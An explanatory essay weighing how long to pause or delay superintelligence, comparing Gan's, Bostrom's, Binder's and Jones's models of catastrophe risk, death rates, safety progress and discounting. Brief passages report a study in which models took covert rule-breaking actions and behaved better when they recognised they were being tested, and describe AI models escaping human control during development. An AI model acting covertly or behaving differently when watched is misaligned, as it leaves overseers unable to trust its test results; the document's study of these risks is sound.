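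Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of every later model. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over all 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511.

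Gan infers how fast safety knowledge grows by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, with safety research getting its usual 5% of computing power. The wait itself adds only 0.018 to *H*, because the first model isn't very dangerous. The year's research must therefore cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or by 8.3% a month. If safety research got all the computing power, the hazard would halve every 2.9 months. Twenty times the computing power produces less than three times the progress because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns.

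Gan then asks whether a company can keep the hazard below about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit. Reducing it to the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The company has 30 months in total, so it cannot succeed if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes.

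The policy he proposes starts with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. The company then develops AI at its original speed, a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy stays within the limit if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

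The risk of losing control falls from 75% to 8%, a drop of 67 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, a one-year delay would need to reduce the risk of everyone dying by 0.75 points to break even. The drop is about 90 times that, so the delay would still break even if only one loss of control in 90 killed everyone. Withholding existing AI from customers may also cause deaths, but even counting 30 months of deaths from all causes would raise the break-even reduction only to about 1.9 points.

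### How much of the fall comes from delay

Gan's policy also moves computing power from customers to safety research, which could be done without a delay. The table separates the effect of this shift from the effect of the delay, assuming that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario. The 29% comes from solving his equations for a case he doesn't report.

| Policy | Delay | Catastrophe risk |
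|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% of computing power on safety | None | 75% |
| Full speed, 25% on safety | None | 46% |
| Full speed, 50% on safety and nothing for customers | None | 29% |
| Pause with 55% on safety, then the original pace with 5% | 12 months | 15% |
| Pause with 100% on safety, then the original pace with 87.5% | 12 months | 2% |

If customers get nothing either way, the year's delay lowers the risk from 29% to 2%. That 27-point drop is far more than the delay needs to break even, but it is little more than a third of the total fall from 75% to 2%.

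The conclusion also holds at starting risks well below 75%. Gan runs the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%, with the pause removing the same proportion of the hazard, about 63%. A 12-month pause then cuts a 10% risk to 3.8% and a 5% risk to 1.9%. If AI could avert every death, the pause would still break even at any starting risk above about 1.2%.

The proportion itself is a guess. The AI Futures Project gave its 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Its 40% was for a system of risk limits, and Gan also assumed that a year's pause would achieve the same. The 2.9 months per halving and the final 8% follow from these judgments, which Gan says are not estimates. He also calculates that if safety research achieves only a quarter as much, a year's pause that moves research computing power to safety still lowers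 the risk by about 21 percentage points.

The two works differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down in the late stages, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AIs could help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is right at the start. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on stops applying to later models, the best time to start is month nine. The advantage of waiting is small, however, since the pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45.

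### Other estimates

Few people have said how much risk a year's delay would remove. Some who favour slowing down think a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would allow far more safety work in total. Halving the risk over five years means removing about 13% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom calls this yearly fraction the rate of safety progress and tries a wide range of values. Barnett used a deliberately generous figure of ten years for the same halving.

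Each estimate implies a starting risk below which the delay isn't worth it. The table counts only deaths and includes the two rates of safety progress that Houlden tried in his extension of Jones's model.

| Estimate or assumption | Share of the risk removed | Lowest starting risk at which delay breaks even, if every death is avertable | If a third are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, ten-year pause | Half | 15% | 5% |
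| Supporters of a five-year slowdown | Half | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Houlden, one year, slower progress | A tenth | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Houlden, one year, faster progress | A fifth | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Gan, one-year pause | About 63% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks the starting risk is 10% and that a delay could avert a third of it should accept every delay in the table, even Barnett's, while someone who puts the starting risk at 1% should accept only Gan's.

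### Evidence that safety work helps

Researchers can measure how much training reduces a model's misbehaviour in tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. The training reduced the share of test cases in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

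In 2026 Amodei argued that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a year's delay now would improve safety more than a year's delay would have then. But nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and Gan doesn't think regulators can rely on Amodei's argument in place of a numerical estimate.

It is especially hard to know whether methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones. If all the early knowledge carries over, Gan's learn-first policy stays within its limits even if safety research is 31% less productive than he assumes. If only half carries over, research has to be 7% more productive than he assumes for the policy to stay within them.

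Better safety methods can also encourage developers to take more risks. Binder warns that selfish developers would accept larger risks than are good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce risk. If a method halves the danger of launching and a developer responds by launching without further safety work, much of the gain could disappear.

### How a pause could backfire

A slowdown can raise the risk even without a rival. Suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, while the risk at full speed is still 75%. A company that keeps to his monthly limit then has to develop AI so slowly that the small monthly risks add up to 95%.

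A delay can also add risk by letting rivals catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk limit in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's. The limit slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

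Computing power may pile up during a pause and cause a burst of progress when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the burst takes the company through the most dangerous levels faster and it builds up less state risk. But this assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. If haste makes each advance riskier, the burst could do harm. Even without that effect, a pause that begins in month 15 raises the risk by almost eight points if safety research achieves nothing. Supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also stop computing power from growing and algorithms from improving.

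The growth of computing power also makes secret projects more dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months if it broke the agreement at once, but in under six if it waited two years. The leader would then have less time to respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. The AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause from 2035 would need much more favorable conditions than these.

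Inspectors could count chips and audit data centres, and some supporters of a pause think large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material. Inspections would help enforce a pause on big civilian projects, but Bostrom worries that national security exemptions could move AI development from companies into the military, and that work could go underground or to less cooperative countries.

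He also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He assumes that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so people would lose 97% of their potential remaining years under a permanent ban. If catastrophe risk is low, a 1% chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent does as much harm as adding 0.97 percentage points of catastrophe risk, which is more harm than all the deaths during that year. If AI would add only 20 years of life, the same chance is equivalent to about 0.33 points. Some supporters expect a global pause to have no fixed length and to end when people agree that AI is safe, or agree to take the risk. Such a pause is less likely to end too early, but more likely to never end.

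If a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A long pause also leaves more time for a war or some other shock to put less careful people in charge of AI. If such a shock has a 1% chance each year and would raise catastrophe risk by 20 percentage points, each year of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to that risk.

Supporters of a pause reply that many of these are examples of a pause failing, not of a successful pause doing harm. But nobody can know in advance whether a pause will succeed. If a one-year pause has a 70% chance of lowering catastrophe risk by three percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by five, it lowers the risk by 0.6 points on average. That is too little to justify the pause if AI could avert every death during that year, but more than enough if it could avert a third of them.

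### Paying for safety instead

Spending might reduce the risk without any delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, and spread over 20 years it equals roughly 6% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit the spread of Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

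The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Half of the risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. According to his equations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then repeats the calculation ten million times with different inputs, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two thirds of cases. In the other third it is nearly always zero, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

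These results are too high on Jones's own numbers. He values removing all of the removable risk in the main example at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. The equations measure the value of life in years of income and spending in ten-year blocks, without converting between them. With the conversion, the best spending is zero in the main example and 15.8% a year for a starting risk of 10%. The average of 8.1% has the same problem. The simpler calculation of $100,000 a person is unaffected and still justifies heavy spending if the risk is large or cheap to reduce.

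Converting the harm from delay into dollars allows a comparison with spending on safety. If AI could avert a third of deaths, a one-year delay would do as much harm as 0.25 percentage points of catastrophe risk, equivalent to $25,000 per American. On Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, spending that much on safety would remove about 9% of the risk. If supporters of a five-year slowdown are right, a one-year delay would remove about 13%, so delay would be better. If AI could avert every death, the harm from delay would be equivalent to $75,000 per American. Spending that much would remove about 23% of the risk, more than the delay would, so spending would be better.

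Neither percentage is reliable enough to decide between extra money and a delay, and a government could choose both. Extra money can pay for computing power and researchers, but treaties and long tests still take time. A delay without extra money may also achieve little. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk by at most 12 percentage points if all computing power goes to customers, but by 55 or more if the computing power used for research is moved to safety work.

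## Finding the best length of delay

The best delay ends when another month of waiting would cause as many deaths as it prevented. A delay that breaks even may be longer than this. For example, if safety researchers make most of their progress in the first year, a five-year delay may prevent more deaths than it causes and still be worse than a one-year delay.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best length of delay for a wide range of risks and rates of safety progress. The paper was released in February 2026 and is still in its first version.

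### Now or never

The paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. With the life expectancies given earlier, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching is better if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. If superintelligence raises life expectancy to only 60 years, the cutoff is 33%. Each cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If life after launch is also twice as good, the ratios halve and the cutoffs rise to 98.6% and 67%.

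When the paper appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, would do just as well by this measure. Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to call a 97% risk "acceptable". It is only the level at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and life expectancy doesn't reflect how unequally people share the extra years.

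### When to stop waiting

The timing model assumes that AI developers could launch today and that all the catastrophe risk comes at launch. Let *p* be the risk if they launched now, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before launch, and *m*₁ the much lower death rate afterwards, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 1,400.

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by *r* × *p* a year. Meanwhile, people die at the rate *m*, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *p* of living to 1,400. The survivors get some extra ordinary life before the gamble, which is a small benefit of waiting. A year of it is 1/1,400 of the long life at stake, the same number as *m*₁. So it is worth waiting as long as

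*r* × *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

This is the break-even test from earlier, applied to each moment of a delay instead of the whole. The risk *p* falls over time, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows until they are equal. The best delay is the time this takes:

best delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln( *p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *m*₁) )

Here *p* is the starting risk. If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

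Suppose the starting risk is 20%, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the mortality hazard is Bostrom's 2.5%. Because the risk falls continuously, a 10% yearly fall means an *r* of 0.105. At first, waiting is barely worthwhile, since it lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year while the deaths from delay are equivalent to 1.9 points. After eight months the risk is down to 18.6%, and the yearly benefit and harm of waiting are both about 2.0 points, so this is the best time to launch.

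The second column of this table gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The other columns give Bostrom's best delays for four starting risks.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
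| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, the best delay is longer when safety work removes 50% of the remaining risk each year than when it removes 10% or 90%. At 10%, safety work is so slow that only the first 1.4 percentage points of risk reduction are worth waiting for. At 50%, it is worth waiting about two and a half years, halving the risk each year. At 90%, it is worth waiting for an even lower risk, but the risk falls tenfold each year, so the delay is short. The best delay is longest, at about 3.3 years, when safety work removes about a quarter of the remaining risk each year.

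The reader who objected to the 97% also reprogrammed the model and found a mistake in Bostrom's table. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

### Binder's earlier rule

Damon Binder published a simpler version of this rule in 2021, and Bostrom cites it. Binder asked when to launch a superintelligence that might destroy humanity but would otherwise protect it from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In his model, the hazard of waiting is the yearly chance of human extinction from another cause. Ordinary deaths don't count, because humanity survives them. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly rise in the chance of success equals that hazard, or *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = hazard.

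In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 30 years. At the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's figures give a best delay of eight months, mainly because his hazard is 25 times as high.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the same test to value each month of a pause, but lets the amount of safety research during the pause vary.

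### The death rate in the model

Bostrom assumes a 2.5% yearly risk of death, which is roughly that of a 70-year-old and more than three times the world's death rate. He chose it because people who faced that risk every year would live another 40 years on average. But 2.5% of 8.3 billion people is 207 million deaths a year, or about 570,000 a day. The introduction to his paper gives 170,000 a day, or 0.75% of the population a year.

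With a hazard of 0.75%, the best delay at 20% risk and 10% progress is about 11 years instead of eight months. The first year of waiting still lowers the risk by about two points, but the harm from the delay is now equivalent to only half a point. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to 6%.

A constant death rate of 0.75% a year is also wrong, because it implies that people have 133 years left on average. Today's rate is low because so many people are young, but this calculation counts only people alive now, and their death rate will rise as they age. A rate that starts at 0.75% and grows by a factor of 1.038 each year fits both today's death rate and an average of 40 remaining years. It reaches 1.1% after ten years and 2.5% after about 32.

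The rule for when to stop waiting also works with a changing hazard, since the harm from waiting another month depends only on how many people would die in that month. With the rising hazard, the best delay is 8.4 years, or 9.6 years if the hazard rises by only 2% a year.

| Risk removed each year | Best delay, hazard 2.5% | Hazard 0.75% | Hazard 0.75%, rising 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
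| 5% | none | 10.7 years | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 11.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |

The delays in this table assume a starting risk of 20%. The choice of death rate matters most when safety work removes 5% to 10% of the risk a year. Barnett's assumption that a ten-year pause would halve the risk implies that it falls by about 7% a year, while halving it in five years implies 13% a year. If researchers could remove 90% of the risk in a year, hardly anyone would die during the wait at any of these death rates.

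Missing the best delay by a few years does little harm. With the rising hazard and 10% progress, an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 80% if launch is immediate, 84% after a four-year delay, 85% after the best delay of 8.4 years, and 82% after 15 years. The model therefore gives a reasonably strong case for waiting several years, but a weak one for choosing eight years over five.

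These figures still assume that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. If it would prevent only a third, and one counts deaths instead of years of life, the best delay rises from 8.4 years to about 15. This result also assumes that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for 15 years, which it may not.

### What critics said about the constants

The long discussion on LessWrong hardly touches on the death rate. One commenter comes closest by asking whether a model that gives a best delay of three years would give three years again a year later, and so on for ever, since the people then alive would still have 40 years left on average. It wouldn't, because safety work would have lowered the risk in the meantime. The model would then give two years, since the risk at which to launch stays the same.

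In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doesn't dispute the death rate either. He mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, mostly ignores their other preferences and never mentions their consent. He also finds it appalling that Bostrom's paper sometimes favours an immediate launch despite a 95% risk of killing everyone.

In the basic timing model, that happens only if safety never improves. Waiting then cannot lower the risk, so the choice is roughly between taking the gamble now and never taking it, and the 95% risk is below the 97% cutoff. But this result depends on the high death rate. At an annual death rate of 0.75%, another year of ordinary life is worth more to an average person than avoiding the small chance of dying that year and missing a gamble they would probably lose. With the rising death rate, the best time for the gamble is about 17 years away, when the people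 now alive are older and have less to lose.

The reader who found the mistake in the table also noticed that a large risk can remain at the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. With the rising hazard, the best delay is about 17 years and the remaining risk is 21%. The more realistic death rate therefore leads to a longer delay, but a model that compares catastrophe only with ordinary deaths among people alive today can still favour launching at a one-in-five risk of killing everyone.

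### Longer and better lives after launch

Bostrom concedes that he picked the 1,400-year lifespan somewhat arbitrarily. At 50% risk and 10% progress, replacing it with a million years shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The formula therefore doesn't support one reader's complaint that a million-year lifespan would have made immediate launch the best choice for almost any plausible inputs.

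Making the future longer hardly changes the best length of delay. Someone who dies while waiting loses the same future as someone killed by a launch that goes wrong, so if that future becomes a thousand times longer, both losses grow a thousandfold and their ratio stays the same. The only change is that the ordinary life people enjoy while waiting becomes relatively less important, and it counted for little to begin with.

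Better lives after launch also shorten the best delay. At 20% risk and 10% progress, making life after launch twice as good shortens Bostrom's best delay from 8.1 months to 6.4, and making it infinitely good shortens the delay to 4.8 months. With the rising hazard, making life infinitely good shortens the delay only from 8.4 years to 7.9.

The best delay is much longer if superintelligence brings a much smaller benefit. If it gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the formula with a hazard of 2.5% would give a best delay of almost 11 years instead of eight months. People who died during the wait would lose only a little more than they would have lost anyway, while in a catastrophe everyone would still lose their remaining 40 years.

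In this version of the model, survivors lose nothing by starting their 1,400 years later. If later years count for less, even survivors lose by postponing a better life. With a 3% annual discount rate and the same risk and progress, Bostrom's best delay is 2.6 years if life after launch is no better than now, but zero if it is twice as good. In his models, giving less value to each extra year of life generally lengthens the best delay.

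### Develop quickly, then pause

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once there is a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He divides the time from then on into four stages. In his main examples, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

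The first two stages last 16 months and remove 48% of the risk. For many starting risks, the best pause ends when one of these stages does, because the next stage removes risk much more slowly. The table below assumes that the system is ready now and the third stage removes 5% a year. Bostrom's figures also include a 3% discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life and some aversion to risk. The last two columns leave these out and use the rising death rate. Leaving them out does not by itself change the pauses here, since the simpler calculation matches Bostrom's pauses when the hazard is 2.5%.

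| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause, Bostrom | Best pause, rising death rate | Risk left at launch, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0.3 years | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 20% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 8.2 years | 31% |

At a 20% risk, the best pause is the same under either assumed death rate, because the second stage is productive enough to be worth waiting for and the third is too slow. Bostrom's own tests suggest the same. If the yearly death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system was ready, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at a 20% risk, though it would rise to 6.3 years at 50% and 18 years at 80%. But if the death rate doubled to 5%, the best pause at a 20% risk would fall to 6.6 months.

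Bostrom thinks a sudden change at that point is more likely to be for the worse, since AI just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or set off a war. When a reader asked for more attention to other ways of extending life, he agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He added that AI might speed up those advances even before superintelligence, which is another reason to pause as late as possible.

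If a pause reduces risk most once the system exists, the time before that is relatively wasteful. Bostrom therefore lets the decision-maker shorten development as well as choose the length of the pause. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year during that time. Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best policy in his model is to skip the five years entirely, if that were possible, and launch after a 1.3-year pause.

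The advice to develop quickly is less robust than the advice to pause. With the rising death rate, skipping the five years is still best at a starting risk of 20%. At 50%, however, the best launch date is about ten years away instead of 1.3 years, and most or all of the normal development time is worth using. Even slow safety work is worth waiting for when it removes 5% of a large risk and few people die each year.

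Fast development also looks better in this model than it should, because no catastrophe can happen before launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, AI models can escape human control while companies are still developing stronger ones. Later research may be more productive, but it cannot protect anyone from the dangers of earlier AI models. If those dangers are substantial, rushing to build the final system to study it could cause the catastrophe that the later pause was supposed to prevent.

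There is little direct evidence for the size of the burst. Researchers will probably learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, but the rates of 70% and 25% a year are assumptions. If progress were 5% a year throughout, with no burst, the best pause at a 20% risk would be zero with Bostrom's death rate and more than six years with the rising one. The case for some delay therefore doesn't depend on the burst, but the case for leaving the delay until the end does.

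A company in the lead might manage part of such a pause alone. Bostrom finds a solo pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. The first stage takes less than four months and removes 30% of the risk, so it could fit within a lead of a few months. The closest rival might catch up with a paused leader in about a year, so the full 16 months would probably require an agreement. That agreement would also have to end, and Bostrom worries that the people in charge of a launch may always be healthy and fairly young, which would give them good personal reasons to put it off again.

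### Launching on test results

A fixed pause has the same length however safe the system turns out to be. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how risky the system is when it is ready. The risk of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, and the decision-maker uses each result to revise the estimate of the risk.

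By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the estimate falls to 24%, because safer systems are more likely to pass. If it fails, the estimate rises to 64%. The test therefore changes the estimate by 16 or 24 percentage points, more than the 10-point reduction from the earlier safety work.

The tests are much worse at telling moderately dangerous systems apart. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. Even ten passes in a row would only roughly triple the odds that a system is the safer of the two. These tests can help people avoid launching a system that would almost certainly kill everyone, but they are of little use for showing that the risk is below 1%.

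When the system can be tested, the best policy is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. In the example where the system is ready now and the risk falls by 5% a year in the third stage, the average wait is 1.4 years if the risk is really 1%, 2.7 years if it is 20% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Someone who knew that the risk was 1% would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year wait is due to uncertainty about the risk.

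Testing doesn't always lengthen the wait. Bostrom compares the best policy with tests to the best fixed pause without them, averaged over the seven possible risks:

| Time until the system is ready, and yearly progress in the third stage | Average pause without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
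| Ready now, 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| Five years, 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Ten years, 10% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In the third row, tests lengthen the pause by about a year and a half and lower the risk at launch by 3.6 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, the deaths during that extra wait are equivalent to about 3.3 points of risk, so the gain is small. At 0.75% a year, they are equivalent to about one point, so waiting for the test results is clearly worthwhile. In the second row, tests bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk by 1.5 points. That is worthwhile at a death rate of 2.5% but slightly worse than break-even at 0.75%, so with a realistic death rate the best policy would require better results before launch.

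Bostrom measures the benefit as the rise in expected utility, which ranges from 0.06% to 3.6% across eight scenarios. He says the gains are small partly because the tests in his model are rare and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

Real tests could also be less informative than these. In the model, dangerous systems fail in proportion to their danger, but current AI systems often recognise tests and behave better during them. If a dangerous system passed as often as a safe one, a pass would be no evidence of safety, and a decision-maker who trusted it would launch too early. As Bostrom points out, even good tests are useless if the people in charge launch regardless of the results. A company whose closest rival is three months behind may find it hard to wait years after a failed test.

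## Choosing a time horizon and a discount rate

Bostrom calculates the best delays by counting every year that people now alive might live, including years more than a millennium away. A shorter time horizon leaves out the distant years, while a discount rate keeps them but gives them less weight. Either can determine whether AI is worth launching at all, but they usually have much less effect on the break-even risk reduction for a short delay.

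### Ten years, a century and a millennium

The table is for an average person whose yearly risk of death starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year. A successful launch immediately cuts that yearly risk to 1 in 1,400. The table counts only the years this person lives before each horizon, and its last column assumes a starting risk of 10%.

| Horizon | Years lived without AI | Years lived after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Break-even reduction for a one-year delay |
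|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6 | 10.0 | 3.8% | none |
| 100 years | 40 | 97 | 59% | 0.52 points |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 715 | 94% | 0.61 points |

Over ten years, AI adds less than five months to the average life, because most people would have survived the decade anyway. Avoiding an early death therefore matters most. A one-year delay is worthwhile even if it raises the risk by almost half a percentage point, because a year of ordinary life before taking the risk is a tenth of the period counted. These figures assume that the medicine works immediately. If the first benefits come in the sixth year, as in the earlier example with lags, the highest acceptable risk over ten years falls from 3.8% to about 0.3%.

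Lengthening the time horizon from a century to a millennium hardly changes the break-even reduction in catastrophe risk, because the potential benefits of AI and the losses from a catastrophe both grow.

A ten-year horizon is hard to defend, because it counts the death of a child next year as a loss of only nine years. Someone who doubts that AI can end ageing should give long lives a lower probability instead of ignoring all years after a cutoff. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of raising life expectancy to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would then give a higher life expectancy than never launching if the risk of catastrophe were below 77%.

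### Different horizons for benefits and harms

Some calculations count benefits over a long future but harms over a short one. Suppose someone credits each person saved from an ordinary death with 1,400 years, but counts only 40 lost years for each person killed by a catastrophe. To break even, a one-year delay would then need to lower the risk by 26 percentage points, instead of the 0.75 needed if both deaths counted for the same number of years.

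Deaths from a catastrophe and deaths during a delay should be measured over the same horizon, because both groups lose the long life. The alternative to launching now is a later and safer launch, after which the people killed in the catastrophe could have expected 1,400 years. The 40 years would be right if the alternative were never launching, because that is how long they would otherwise have lived.

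The opposite mistake is to count a million years of descendants as lost in an extinction but only this year's deaths as the harm from delay. If an earlier launch would make every later generation better off, a delay harms them too. Counting that harm adds little to the case for speed, though, because losing one good year out of a million is equivalent to only 0.0001 percentage points of extinction risk.

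Barnett defends a short horizon by arguing that nobody can predict the distant future. He says experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions. But he also expects the people whom AI saves to live much longer, and most of those extra years would also come more than 30 years from now.

If we count only the next 30 years, whether or not AI is launched, launching is better than never launching only when the risk of catastrophe is below 14%. At a starting risk of 10%, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.29 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed with a 1,000-year horizon. Barnett would still be right to refuse a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by only one percentage point, because an average person would live 26.1 of the next 30 years with that delay and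 26.7 with an immediate launch.

### Why discounting can push either way

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today, and a year of life a century from now counts 5% as much. Bostrom's discount rate reflects only impatience, because his model already includes the chance of dying before the later years arrive. At 3%, the 40 years he assumes for an ordinary life count as 18, and the 1,400 years he assumes for a long life count as 33. This makes the long life worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, compared with 35 times as much without discounting.

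If life after launch is no better than life now, discounting favours waiting. The extra centuries of life that a successful launch could bring lose most of their weight, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would also destroy, keep most of theirs. If life after launch is much better, discounting can favour speed, because impatient people also lose something by waiting for the improvement.

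The table gives the best delay when the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The columns for Bostrom's model use his constant death rate of 2.5%, and the last two use the rising death rate. Bostrom doesn't report the undiscounted figures for life twice as good or any figures with the rising death rate, so those come from solving his equations.

| Discount rate | Life no better, Bostrom | Life twice as good, Bostrom | Life no better, rising death rate | Life twice as good, rising death rate |
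|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 14.9 years | 14.7 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 15.7 years | 11.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 16.5 years | 10.0 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 17.4 years | 8.2 years |

If life after launch is ten times as good, Bostrom's best delay at 3% falls further, to 4.1 years.

How much better must life become before discounting favours speed? In his equations, discounting shortens the best delay if life after launch is more than

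1 + (death rate before launch − death rate after launch) ÷ rate of safety progress

times as good as life now. With his death rates and 10% progress a year, the turning point is 1.23, so life has to be 23% better. With a death rate of 1%, which the rising rate reaches after about eight years, 9% is enough. That is a low bar for a technology that might end disease and poverty.

The slower safety progress is, the better life after launch has to be before discounting favours launching sooner. With progress of 1% a year and Bostrom's death rate, it has to be about 3.4 times as good as now. If quality of life only doubles, a higher discount rate therefore lengthens the best delay. At a starting risk of 80%, the best delay is 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5%, 27 years with 3% and 31 years with 5%.

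The choice of discount rate matters most when progress is slow. At a starting risk of 50%, with 1% progress and life no better after launch, it is best to launch at once if there is no discounting. At discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, the best delays are 3, 29 and 56 years. After 56 years at a death rate of 2.5%, three quarters of the people now alive would be dead, so for people now alive the result at 5% is close to a recommendation never to launch. If life after launch is twice as good, immediate launch is best at all three rates.

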